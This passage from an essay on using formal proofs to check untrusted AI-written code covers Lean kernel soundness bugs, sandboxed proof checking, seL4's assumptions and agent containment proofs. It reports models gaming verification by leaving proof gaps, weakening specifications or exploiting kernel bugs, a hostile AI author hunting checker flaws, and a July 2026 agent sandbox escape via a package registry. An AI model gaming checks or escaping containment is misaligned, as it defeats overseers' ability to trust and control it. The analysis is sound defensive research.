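Proof-carrying code originally had a weakness because the host also had to trust the software that derives the statement in step 3. *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (Necula and Schneck, 2003) lets the untrusted author supply most of this software too. The author's software has to follow a fixed protocol when it interacts with a small trusted part, and the host needs to trust only that part.

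In some popular systems, such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds specifications and invariants to a program, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. This saves a lot of work, but the solver is a large program, and normally no small kernel checks its reasoning. Hints from an untrusted AI still cannot make a correct solver accept a false claim, but people have to trust much more software than they do with Metamath or Lean.

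### How well AI authors now do

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call vericoding. For example, a model must write a program that adds two numbers given as lists of binary digits, and prove that the resulting list represents their sum. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, which is for Rust programs.

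Nine models tried a large selection of these tasks. Each had five attempts per task, or ten on one especially hard set, and received the error messages between attempts. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Lean is the only one of the three with a small kernel, so it best suits people who want to trust as little as possible, but the models did worst in it. Bursuc and colleagues think the main reason is that the models' Lean training data is mostly mathematics and includes little code verification.

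An attempt counted as a success if the proof checker accepted it and a separate script found no known trick in it. Lean and Dafny let programmers mark a gap in an unfinished proof and carry on, and some models tried to leave such gaps in. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Once people think of these tricks, they can easily block them by rejecting proofs with gaps and not letting the model edit the specification.

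Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the successful solutions. In about 9% of these cases the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation from another language. So nearly a quarter of the sample had valid proofs of something other than what people had originally wanted. The errors were in the specifications, which the models' solutions did satisfy. When the specification was weak, the models often produced a trivial solution, just as a program that never opens the valve would satisfy the requirement that the tank never overflows.

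Later systems do far better, although the comparison is not exact because they also do much more work on each task. Yao let GPT-5.4 call on the model 50 times per task and search Lean's library, and it solved 95% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. In 2025, no single model had solved more than about 15% of the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues took from a collection called VERINA. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system, built around an ordinary commercial model, that settled all 189 tasks in that collection, either by proving the statement or by showing that it was false as written.

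If the checker is sound, letting a model make more attempts does not make the accepted proofs less reliable. A proof accepted on the 50th attempt is as good as one accepted on the first. But if the checker has a flaw that lets it accept invalid proofs, each extra attempt gives the model another chance to find it.

Results on harder tasks are mixed. The system that settled VERINA proved only 1,054 of 2,000 statements about programs from programming competitions. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with one attempt at each problem in another competition set, wrote correct code for 92% of them. When it was given the code and the specification and had to write only the proof, it succeeded on 14%. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that the best AI agents solved more than 80% of 849 tasks from real Verus projects, but that these tasks came with the relevant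 lemmas, the smaller results that a proof builds on. In a real project, an agent would have to find those itself.

These tests define success differently, and some of the differences matter for safety. *Vero* (2026) requires agents to build whole collections of verified code and counts only complete solutions. If an agent proves nine of ten requirements, the tenth may be difficult to prove, or the program may violate it. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports three scores, for proofs that satisfy the benchmark's rules, proofs that use only permitted axioms, and proofs that independent checkers also accept. In that paper's test, Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks, which were a subset of a 500-task benchmark.

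A program can also pass a proof check without doing what its user asked for. *AlgoVeri* (2026) had models implement well-known algorithms, and Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell by about 15% once solutions also had to follow the instructions. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that passing the proof check and passing ordinary tests measure different things. People who can also run tests have good reason to do so, since a failed test may reveal that the specification left something out.

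Scores are even higher in pure mathematics. By the end of October 2026, four models had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a private set of problems that require formal proofs.

That month OpenAI also published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Kang and Kim report that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The collection contained 722 manuscripts according to press reports, and 719 as of 9 October according to OpenAI. Many come with a version in Lean. If the kernel accepts that version and is sound, the formal statement has a valid proof, however the model found it. But OpenAI had not formalised all the results, and it warned that some of the others could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check the unformalised results for gaps themselves, as they would in a stranger's paper, without a program to detect any they miss. The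 standard reply to the circularity objection is therefore not yet available for these results.

One of the results with a Lean version is that the Riemann zeta function, which number theorists use to study the primes, is never zero at a complex number whose real part is greater than 7/8. OpenAI did not follow its usual procedure in producing this result, but people don't need to rely on that procedure because the kernel's check does not depend on it. People still have to check that the formal statement is about the function and region that number theorists mean, and the catalogue of formal versions listed its own review status as unchecked.

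### What a valid proof still assumes

The trusted base includes four conditions that Kang and Kim say must hold for a valid safety proof to show that a deployed system is safe. The checker must be sound, the theory the proof is written in must be consistent, the mathematical definitions must mean what people intended, and the model must fit the real system.

An unsound checker might still accept the proof of the tank program that closes the valve at 9.5. The risk is real, since in 2026 Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs that OpenAI's models had helped find.

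A theory is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its denial. By the ordinary rules of logic, such a theory proves everything, including that every dangerous program is safe, and even a perfect checker will accept those proofs. A very ordinary axiom can make a theory inconsistent. One of Necula and Lee's axioms is that adding a number to *e* and subtracting it again gives *e*. They had to restrict it to values of *e* that fit into a 64-bit register, because their processor's arithmetic starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. Without the restriction, adding 0 to *e* = 2⁶⁴ and subtracting it again would give 2⁶⁴ by the axiom but 0 by the definition of the processor's arithmetic, so the theory would prove that 2⁶⁴ = 0. Necula conceded that he had chosen his axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding new ones as he needed them.

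If a theory has enough arithmetic to describe runs of programs, consistency is enough to ensure that it never proves an unsafe program safe, where "safe" means that the program never breaks a given rule. Kang and Kim argue this by supposing that such a theory proves a program safe when it isn't. On some input, the program then breaks the rule after a finite number of steps. The theory can prove each step of that run, so it also proves that the program is unsafe, which makes the theory inconsistent.

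People can't remove this assumption by proving it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but then people have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. But they no longer have to take each new program on faith, because every proof in a given theory relies on the same assumption. Mathematicians have had about a century to find a contradiction in the theories they normally use, and they haven't found one. That is much better evidence than anyone could have about a program that an AI has just written, though it doesn't cover extra axioms that the AI wrote along with the program.

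No calculation can settle whether the definitions match what people intended. In the tank example, "overflow" means a level above 10. If the pipes leak when the level passes 8.5, the proof is still valid, but the definition leaves out a danger. In mathematics, experts can usually check this by reading the definitions. It is less clear that they can do so for a long definition of safety, especially if an AI wrote it.

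Even a good definition refers to a model of the tank, and the real tank may behave differently. Suppose the valve takes two steps to close. When the level rises from 7.9 to 8.9, the program orders the valve to close, but water keeps coming in for two more steps and the level reaches 10.9. The proof contains no mistake, but its fifth line assumes that nothing flows in when the level is 8 or above, which is false for this valve.

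Kang and Kim think that something similar happened in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents started out in an isolated test environment that included a registry, a service from which programs could download software packages. OpenAI's tests had treated the registry as a channel for downloads, but the agents could also make it send requests to other machines. Nobody had proved that the environment was secure. Kang and Kim argue that if someone had proved it secure using a model in which the registry only delivers packages, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

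Mathematicians do not have this last problem, because the objects they study are not deployed in the world. For deployed systems, earlier work also helps least with the assumption that the model matches the real system. People can use the same checker and theory for thousands of proofs, and can reuse many definitions, but they have to compare the model with the real system again for each new system. An attacker may be looking for differences at the same time.

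## Can an untrusted author get a false proof accepted?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has settled it in nearly a century. A second checker, written by other programmers, accepted the proof too. But the proof was wrong and exploited a bug in the kernel, as Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, explained in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

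A bug like this affects far more than one conjecture. Proof assistants have a statement called False, which is never true and implies every other statement. An author who can make the kernel accept a proof of False can therefore make it accept a proof of anything, including the claim that a dangerous program is safe.

### Why a hostile author changes the problem

Paulson notes that many proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs. These bugs did little harm as long as authors were honest, because triggering one tends to take an odd combination of features that people rarely write by accident. If a bug affects one in a trillion of the proofs that honest people might write, and they write a million proofs a year, the chance that anyone encounters it in a given year is about one in a million.

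A sound checker rejects any proof with a false step, but a hostile author can deliberately look for a bug that lets one through. Lean's source code is public, so the author can read the kernel, look for a missing check, and write a proof that is accepted only because the check is missing. This can work even if other people's proofs rarely trigger the bug.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, also distinguishes honest from malicious proof attempts and recommends stricter checks against malicious ones.

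An AI can end up acting maliciously without any larger plan. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, an accepted false proof earns the same reward as a true one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a bet on this subject between two practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas. Max, who works on formal methods and computer security, points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported in 2026 by looking for them, or found some because a model in training was cheating. Both worry that a model trained to get past Lean's kernel and a company's monitoring would also be good at fooling people.

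### Checking a proof without running the author's code

Opening a hostile author's file in Lean and looking for error messages is not a safe way to check a proof. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to define notation and search for proofs, but they can also change what the word "theorem" does in the rest of the file or write to the computer's disk.

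Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator. Its procedure, which *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* and Lean's page for the tool describe, is roughly this:

1. People write a challenge file that states the theorem they want, with a gap where the proof should be. They also list the axioms that the proof may use.
2. The author supplies a solution file. Comparator processes it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is meant to stop the author's code from affecting anything else.
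3. Comparator takes the definitions and proofs out of the sandbox as plain data, in a format that contains nothing the computer could run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem matches the challenge and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Lean's kernel then checks the proof afresh.
5. If people want a second opinion, comparator can also send the data to nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in the programming language Rust.

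With nanoda switched on, a false proof is accepted only if it passes both checkers.

### The bugs of 2026

The first of the summer's Lean bugs did not threaten people who followed this procedure. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. To use the bug, a hostile metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, with access to the kernel's memory. A metaprogram in that position already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. Comparator blocks this attack by keeping the author's code away from the kernel that makes the final check.

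The Collatz bug was worse. The kernel failed to check one part of some definitions of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by listing the ways to build it. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Nesting puts one such type inside another, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the malformed definition, but a metaprogram could bypass that stage.

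Comparator alone gave no protection here, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the malformed definition survives as plain data and comparator passes it to the same faulty kernel. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different one. The proof exploited both bugs.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of the timing. Ramana Kumar published the false proof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's author had fixed the other bug only a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner,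 a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five soundness faults, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of those five faults affected people who used comparator without a second checker.

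Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more faults in September, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them as three routes to a proof of False, all needing deliberately constructed input. One fault was in how the kernel reused the results of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent built two different false proofs from it, and nanoda rejects both. Another was a missing check, and nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited it. The last was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs depend on. It did not affect checkers that do not use that runtime, including nanoda.

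It is unclear from the release notes whether comparator without nanoda would have stopped these three. Nanoda checks exported data, so the false proofs it checked must have passed through export. Lean's own kernel would then probably have accepted them inside comparator too.

| Fixed in | Kind of fault | Would comparator with Lean's kernel alone have stopped it? | Would nanoda have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
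| 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel fault that needs hostile code in the kernel's process | Yes | Not needed |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check on nested inductive types | No | Yes, but not the week-old version |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Missed case in recognising which types are statements | No | Yes |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Reuse of earlier comparisons | Probably not | Yes |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Missing check on the type of a term | Probably not | No |
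| 4.34.0, 14 September | Memory fault in the runtime | Unclear | Yes |

The fifth row is the most troubling because someone who followed the developers' advice and also switched on the second checker could still have accepted a proof of False. Only a third checker, lean4lean, is believed not to have had that fault.

The proof assistant Rocq has a similar record. In 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in its kernel.

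A false proof can also look valid without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny, absurd "proof" of that theorem with Lean's blue checkmarks next to it. The security company found the problem while testing a way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The compiled version of a basic function for cutting up strings of text did not match the function's mathematical description. Lean 4.34.0 also cannot be used with old versions of an outside library it relies on for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in those versions could lead to unsound results in rare cases. So the trusted base has always included more than the few thousand lines of the kernel.

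A hostile author can no longer use any of the listed bugs against an up-to-date checker. People can also keep exported proofs and recheck them after each fix, which they could never do with a human expert's approval. But rechecking comes too late if a system has already acted on a false proof, and a hostile author who finds the next bug will not report it. Thomas bet that Lean's users would catch a cheating AI, but he still expects more soundness bugs.

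### Two checkers and one author

In theory, using two checkers instead of one lets far fewer false proofs through. If each misses 1% of false proofs, and they miss them independently, both miss only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of them, or 1 in 10,000. A third such checker would reduce this to one in a million.

These percentages apply to false proofs produced without regard to the checkers, such as honest mistakes. A hostile author chooses which false proof to submit. If the author finds one that both checkers miss, the chance of acceptance is 100%, not 1 in 10,000. The checkers' bugs do not have to be related. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated ones.

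The developers concluded in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. That conclusion is fair for the July case, but the September fault that got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda weakens the argument, since it shows that two teams can leave out the same check.

Shared origins are one reason checkers fail together. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. Even a programmer who writes a checker from scratch needs to know Lean's rules. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Lean lacks a complete mathematical specification, so in practice the rules are partly whatever the official kernel accepts. A new checker that follows those rules faithfully may therefore reproduce a mistake in the kernel.

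The other reason is that all the checkers face the same author. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the author is capable enough to be dangerous. A capable author finds a usable bug in any given checker 80% of the time, and a less capable one never does. One checker then fails 40% of the time, two fail together 32% of the time, and five fail together 16% of the time. If the failures were independent, two checkers would fail together only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and five about 1% of the time, but every failure depends on the author's ability. Extra checkers therefore help less against an opponent than against accidents, though they still help, because even a capable author has to do more work for each one.

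### Smaller kernels or more checkers

Lean's developers have mostly responded by encouraging more checkers. Slides from Lean (2026) list four kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public test site. The reason, according to the slides, is that "disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". After the Collatz episode, the developers promised to invest in more implementations and more testing.

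Paulson's question, why it is all in the kernel, suggests a different remedy, which is to put less in the kernel. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of about 400 lines (Harrison, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*) that contains only basic rules of logic. Programs outside the kernel use those rules to build recursive functions and inductive types, so a mistake in those programs cannot produce a false theorem. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel handles inductive types and recursion itself, so a mistake there can lead to a false theorem, as it did in July.

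Lean and Rocq use the larger design for two reasons. They keep each proof as an object that other programs can check later, and those objects would become very large if they spelled out every function evaluation, so it is more practical for the kernel to run the functions itself. Users also want to write programs and prove things about them in a single language, which is valuable for safety proofs.

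Carneiro, who leads the lean4lean project, recalls that Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's, partly because unsoundness was periodically reported in Rocq, where many features interact. They presented Lean's simpler foundations and its several external checkers as reasons it would avoid the same trouble. But the Lean 4 kernel gained features over time, and these introduced soundness bugs.

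Against a hostile author, a smaller kernel seems a better remedy than more checkers, because it leaves fewer places for bugs, while adding checkers leaves each one as complicated as before. A person can also read a 400-line kernel in an afternoon. But a small kernel isn't guaranteed to be correct, as Paulson's admission about Isabelle shows. Switching from Lean to HOL Light also has drawbacks, since AI models have had far more practice with Lean, and Lean's huge mathematical library is hard to replace.

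Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a compromise between the two. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones and checks the translation, so people do not have to rely on the kernel's most complicated part. It rejects both false proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the first September fault.

People can also catch false proofs by inspecting suspicious ones. Max bet $256 that within a year somebody will publish a false AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and that at least two experienced Lean users discuss for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas bet against it. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean gives its users many ways to inspect a proof. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code.

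Thomas may well win, but safety proofs may still be at risk. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture is sensational, so experts looked for the trick. The owners of a control program want to believe it is safe, and few outsiders will examine a proof that it is. The proof may also be enormous. Thomas himself calls a small exploit in a large package "a completely different story", since language models can easily produce 100 million lines of code.

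### Checkers with a proof of their own

A proof can establish that a checker is sound, but testing cannot. The proof must show that the rules of the logic derive only true statements from true statements, that the checker's program applies those rules and no others, and that the machine code the computer runs does what the program says.

Researchers have come furthest with HOL Light because its kernel is small. Harrison proved the soundness of a detailed model of the kernel's core, leaving out the rules by which users define new constants and types. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and proved that an implementation of the kernel in the programming language CakeML follows the logic. In a later paper, Kumar et al. describe the larger project's aim as a theorem prover proved correct down to machine code. This work led to a proof assistant called Candle,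 and Kumar is one of its authors. He also published the false Collatz proof, as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle. He therefore had a commercial reason to embarrass Lean, but that doesn't affect whether the bug was real.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean, written in Lean, and an effort to prove it correct in Lean. The work is unfinished, and nested inductive types, where the Collatz bug was, are among the last parts without a formal treatment. A partial proof of soundness gives little protection against an author who can target the parts it doesn't cover.

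The soundness proof also has to be checked by some checker. Harrison used HOL Light to prove things about HOL Light, which looks circular, since an unsound system might accept a false proof of its own soundness. In practice, an accidental bug would have to happen to let this particular proof through, which is unlikely if its writers were honest. Other people can also check the proof with a different system. Even with perfect software, though, the exercise cannot show that the logic itself is free of contradictions.

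### Why the theory cannot vouch for itself

The Lean bugs in the table were faults in programs. The developers said explicitly that the Collatz bug was not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. If the theory contained a contradiction, a second checker could not make up for it. Using the theory to prove its own consistency would also be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent theory can prove that it is consistent.

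Gödel's second incompleteness theorem adds that a consistent theory does not even have such a proof. Let T be a theory with checkable rules and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G.
2. If T had a proof of G, T could confirm that this string of symbols is a proof of G. T would then prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the denial of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it has no proof of G.
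3. The reasoning in step 2 is elementary enough for T to reproduce it. So T proves "if T is consistent, then G".
4. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G. By step 2, T would then be inconsistent.

Harrison instead used the full logic of HOL Light to prove the consistency of a weaker version that lacks the axiom that something infinite exists. He then added an axiom that provides a much larger infinite collection, and used the extended logic to prove the full logic consistent. The first proof does not cover the logic people use, and the second relies on a stronger assumption than the one it supports.

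Lean's theory is in a similar position. According to Carneiro, it is consistent if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent together with axioms for inaccessible cardinals. These are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist, unless ZFC is inconsistent. Set theorists have studied them for decades and found no contradiction. But Carneiro's result is about the theory on paper, and a kernel with a bug can accept proofs that the theory does not allow.

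So trust in the theory has to come from outside it, which raises the question of whether a thousand safety proofs should all depend on one theory. Suppose each theory has a 0.1% chance of being inconsistent, independently of the others. If a thousand systems each rely on a different theory, the probability that at least one theory is inconsistent is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all share one theory, the probability is 0.1%, but all thousand guarantees fail if that theory is inconsistent. The expected number of failed guarantees is one in either case, so this arithmetic gives no reason to prefer a shared theory.

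It is preferable because the 0.1% would not be the same for both. A contradiction is less likely in a theory that mathematicians have long examined and that the AI did not choose. An untrusted author that can pick its own axioms can look for a set whose contradiction is too subtle for people to notice, just as it can look for a bug in a kernel.

Comparator's list of permitted axioms prevents this. The example on Lean's page allows three, all standard in Lean mathematics: the axiom of choice, one that makes equivalent statements equal, and one that concerns treating related objects as equal. If a safety proof needs facts about pumps, pathogens or people, which these axioms don't cover, the theorem has to state them as assumptions, where readers can at least see them. Lean's kernel does not check whether those assumptions contradict one another.

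## Does a proof about a program hold for the computer that runs it?

An 8-bit counter can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 takes it back to 0. Suppose someone proves that a program never makes its counter smaller, using ordinary whole-number arithmetic, in which *x* + 1 is always greater than *x*. A sound proof checker will accept the proof, but the real counter will drop to 0 when the program adds 1 to 255. The proof is about a mathematical model of how the program runs, in which there is no largest number.

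This gap is easy to close by adding the limit to the model. The proof then fails, and the programmer has to deal with the number 255. But what a computer does also depends on other things besides the program. A compiler translates the program into machine instructions. A runtime supplies services such as memory while the program runs. The processor carries out the instructions, and disks, network cards and other devices connect it to the outside. A proof covers any of these only if the model includes it and describes it correctly.

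Computers ought to be the easiest things to model, because people designed them. The designers wrote down what each instruction should do and, unlike someone modeling an economy or an ecosystem, they can replace a component that is too hard to model with a simpler one.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The operating-system core seL4 has been the standard of comparison for such work since 2009. It has full access to the hardware and isolates other programs from one another. (Its developers call it a microkernel, a term unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the system's 8,700 lines of C code behave only as a shorter, more abstract specification allows.

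Klein and colleagues showed that for every step the C program can take, the specification allows a corresponding step, and that the program and the specification still correspond afterwards. So if they correspond at the start, they always will. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the code. Proving the C code correct uncovered 144 defects, after students' projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16.

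Klein and colleagues assumed nothing about the programs that run on top of seL4. In their model, such a program can make any change to the memory it has access to. The results therefore hold whether these programs are "benign, buggy, or malicious". People would want the same from a proof about software that runs an untrusted AI.

The seL4 proofs assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code (processor instructions written directly by programmers) were correct. For some processors, the assumption about the compiler is no longer needed, because an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code. Heiser (2026) notes that the proofs still apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core.

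seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, which means that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs in the conditions it was built for. The code that manages caches, the small fast memories next to the processor, has to be correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. One part of the argument about memory is informal, and the developers ask readers to trust that they thought of every condition it needs.

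The developers regard this list as an achievement, because people can inspect a few specific things instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also advise anyone with doubts to worry about these assumptions before the logic or the proof checker. That advice proved sound in July 2026, when the release notes from seL4 (2026) described two faults in versions with completed proofs. One allowed a program with certain permissions to crash the whole system by ordering a cache operation on memory that was no longer available to it. The other could let one program's processor register value overwrite another's. Klein and colleagues had proved that seL4 can never crash if their assumptions hold. The first fault does not contradict this, because correct cache management is one of the assumptions. For the following release, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and in seL4's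 announcement they thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

### A compression library that an AI proved correct

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, used the AI system Claude Code to write lean-zip, a Lean version of the common data compression library zlib. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), this took about two months and 660 sessions. The AI also proved that lean-zip was correct. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, wrote in *Lean* (2026) that this had been proved for every possible input, rather than tested.

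The main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses the result, the original data comes back. In a version that Lean presented in June, whoever calls the library sets the size limit. The theorem does not cover files that lean-zip did not compress, which are the kind an attacker would send.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how a Claude agent attacked the lean-zip library. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not assume the code was free of bugs and give up early. In about 19 hours it ran more than 105 million tests, using programs that keep altering an input until something breaks. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but did find two other problems.

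One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. The code reserved as much memory as the archive's header specified, without checking that figure against the file's actual size, so a tiny archive could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about this code or formally stated what it should do when a header is false.

The other problem was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. If a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime's calculation of the size went past the largest number the machine can store and started again near 0, as the 8-bit counter does. The runtime then reserved a very small block, and the program could write far beyond its end. The proofs about lean-zip were still valid, since they assume that the runtime works.

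The post compares this result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. The researchers found no bugs in its proven optimisation stages, but found some in a part that nobody had proved correct.

Klein and colleagues first wrote seL4 in the programming language Haskell and then rewrote it by hand in C, partly to avoid depending on Haskell's runtime, which is much bigger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify.

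The faults that affected lean-zip were accidents, but an untrusted author who knew about a fault in the runtime could write a program that triggers it on purpose. The program could have a valid safety proof and still do something on a real machine that cannot happen in the model. So checking the proof removes the need to trust the author only if the model matches the machine for every program the author might submit. A hundred million tests add nothing to a valid proof about the model, but they can help check that match because they test the runtime and the processor.

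### Proving the boundary around an AI agent

To open a file, an AI agent outputs a request, and an ordinary program called an agentic framework carries it out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a property of one such framework rather than of the AI model. The framework is PocketFlow, which is very small and whose interface, in the paper's version, allows four kinds of action. The paper's policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside one folder, may use only the tools on an approved list, and may not exceed a set number of steps.

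In Dafny, they represented the AI as a procedure with nothing inside it that may return any action at all. The proof therefore has to work for every action. Take the rule about files. When the AI requests a file, its path is either inside the permitted folder or outside it. If it is inside, the framework reads the file, which the policy allows. If it is outside, the framework rejects the request and nothing happens, which the policy also allows. Since each step obeys the policy whatever the AI requests, every sequence of steps does too. What the AI wants and how intelligent it is play no part in the argument, so nobody has to trust it. (The full proof matches steps, as seL4's does, between a detailed model of the framework and a simpler one.)

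Claude models wrote the specifications, the models of the framework and the proofs, so the project is a small working example of the arrangement that critics call circular. Dafny checked the proof for each path through the framework in at most 2.5 seconds.

The weak point was again what the proof was about. The specification template that Moon and Varshney supplied for one test agent had no field for the kind of data the agent retrieved. In one version of the experiment, the AI left one of the template's fields empty, so the rule that everything recorded in that field must be permitted was true because nothing was ever recorded there. The specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's automatic checks for bad specifications.

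Even with a good specification, the guarantee depends on an assumption Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, which requires every effect the agent can have on the outside world to pass through the verified interface and appear in the model. For instance, the agent must not be able to reach the network by another route or exploit a fault in the operating system. Moon and Varshney also point out that their theorem is about a model of the framework, not the running Python program. They tested the program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

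Such a model could fail if, for example, it represents files only by their paths. If the permitted folder contains a link to a file stored outside it, the agent can read that file even though the proof is valid.

The interface also has to be narrow. If it lets the agent run any command, a proof about the interface gives very little protection. The method doesn't apply to harmful things an AI tells people, such as lies or manipulation, because these harms depend on the meaning of the text.

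Moon and Varshney argue that their assumption, unlike assumptions about an AI's character, does not become weaker as AI becomes more capable. They are right in the sense that an AI's capability does not affect whether a route around the interface exists. But if one exists, a more capable AI is more likely to find it.

### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI's agents found such a route in July 2026. According to Kang and Kim, the agents ran on an unreleased research model and were tasked with exploiting software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and collected login credentials.

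Kang and Kim point out that a valid proof would not have prevented the escape if its model of the system left out the registry's ability to send requests to other machines. A sandbox blocks only what passes through it. If people can list every route out, they can check that the sandbox guards each one, but the list still has to match the deployed system.

Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes effect exclusivity. If its model had left out the same route, that assumption would have been false and the theorem would not have helped either.

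A more detailed model might have helped. The sandbox was insecure, so if the model had included everything the registry could do, there would have been no valid proof that the sandbox was secure (assuming a consistent theory). But someone would first have had to realise that the model needed to include the registry's ability to send requests.

### Proofs about hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware. Their plan includes devices that act only when given a proof. These would be *provably compliant hardware*, meaning that the hardware itself provably meets a formal specification. If every powerful computer worked this way, agents that escaped from a sandbox could not run their code on one without a proof.

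Anyone who can alter the hardware that checks the proofs can switch the check off, so Tegmark and Omohundro also want devices that detect tampering. Each device would have sensors for conditions such as temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detected an attack, the device would warn the others in its network and erase its own cryptographic keys so that the attacker couldn't take it over. A laboratory might have a similar mechanism that destroys dangerous chemicals or biological materials when someone breaks in.

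Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device. They also recognize that a device that disables itself gives attackers an easy way to shut it down, so the system has to cope with losing some of its parts.

Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. People could prove that it detects every attack in a given model. Establishing that the model includes every attack physics allows is the same kind of problem as establishing that a list of routes out of a sandbox is complete. Tegmark and Omohundro present this as an open research problem, along with the broader problem of limiting the error when a mathematical model only approximates a physical object.

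### Where measurement takes over

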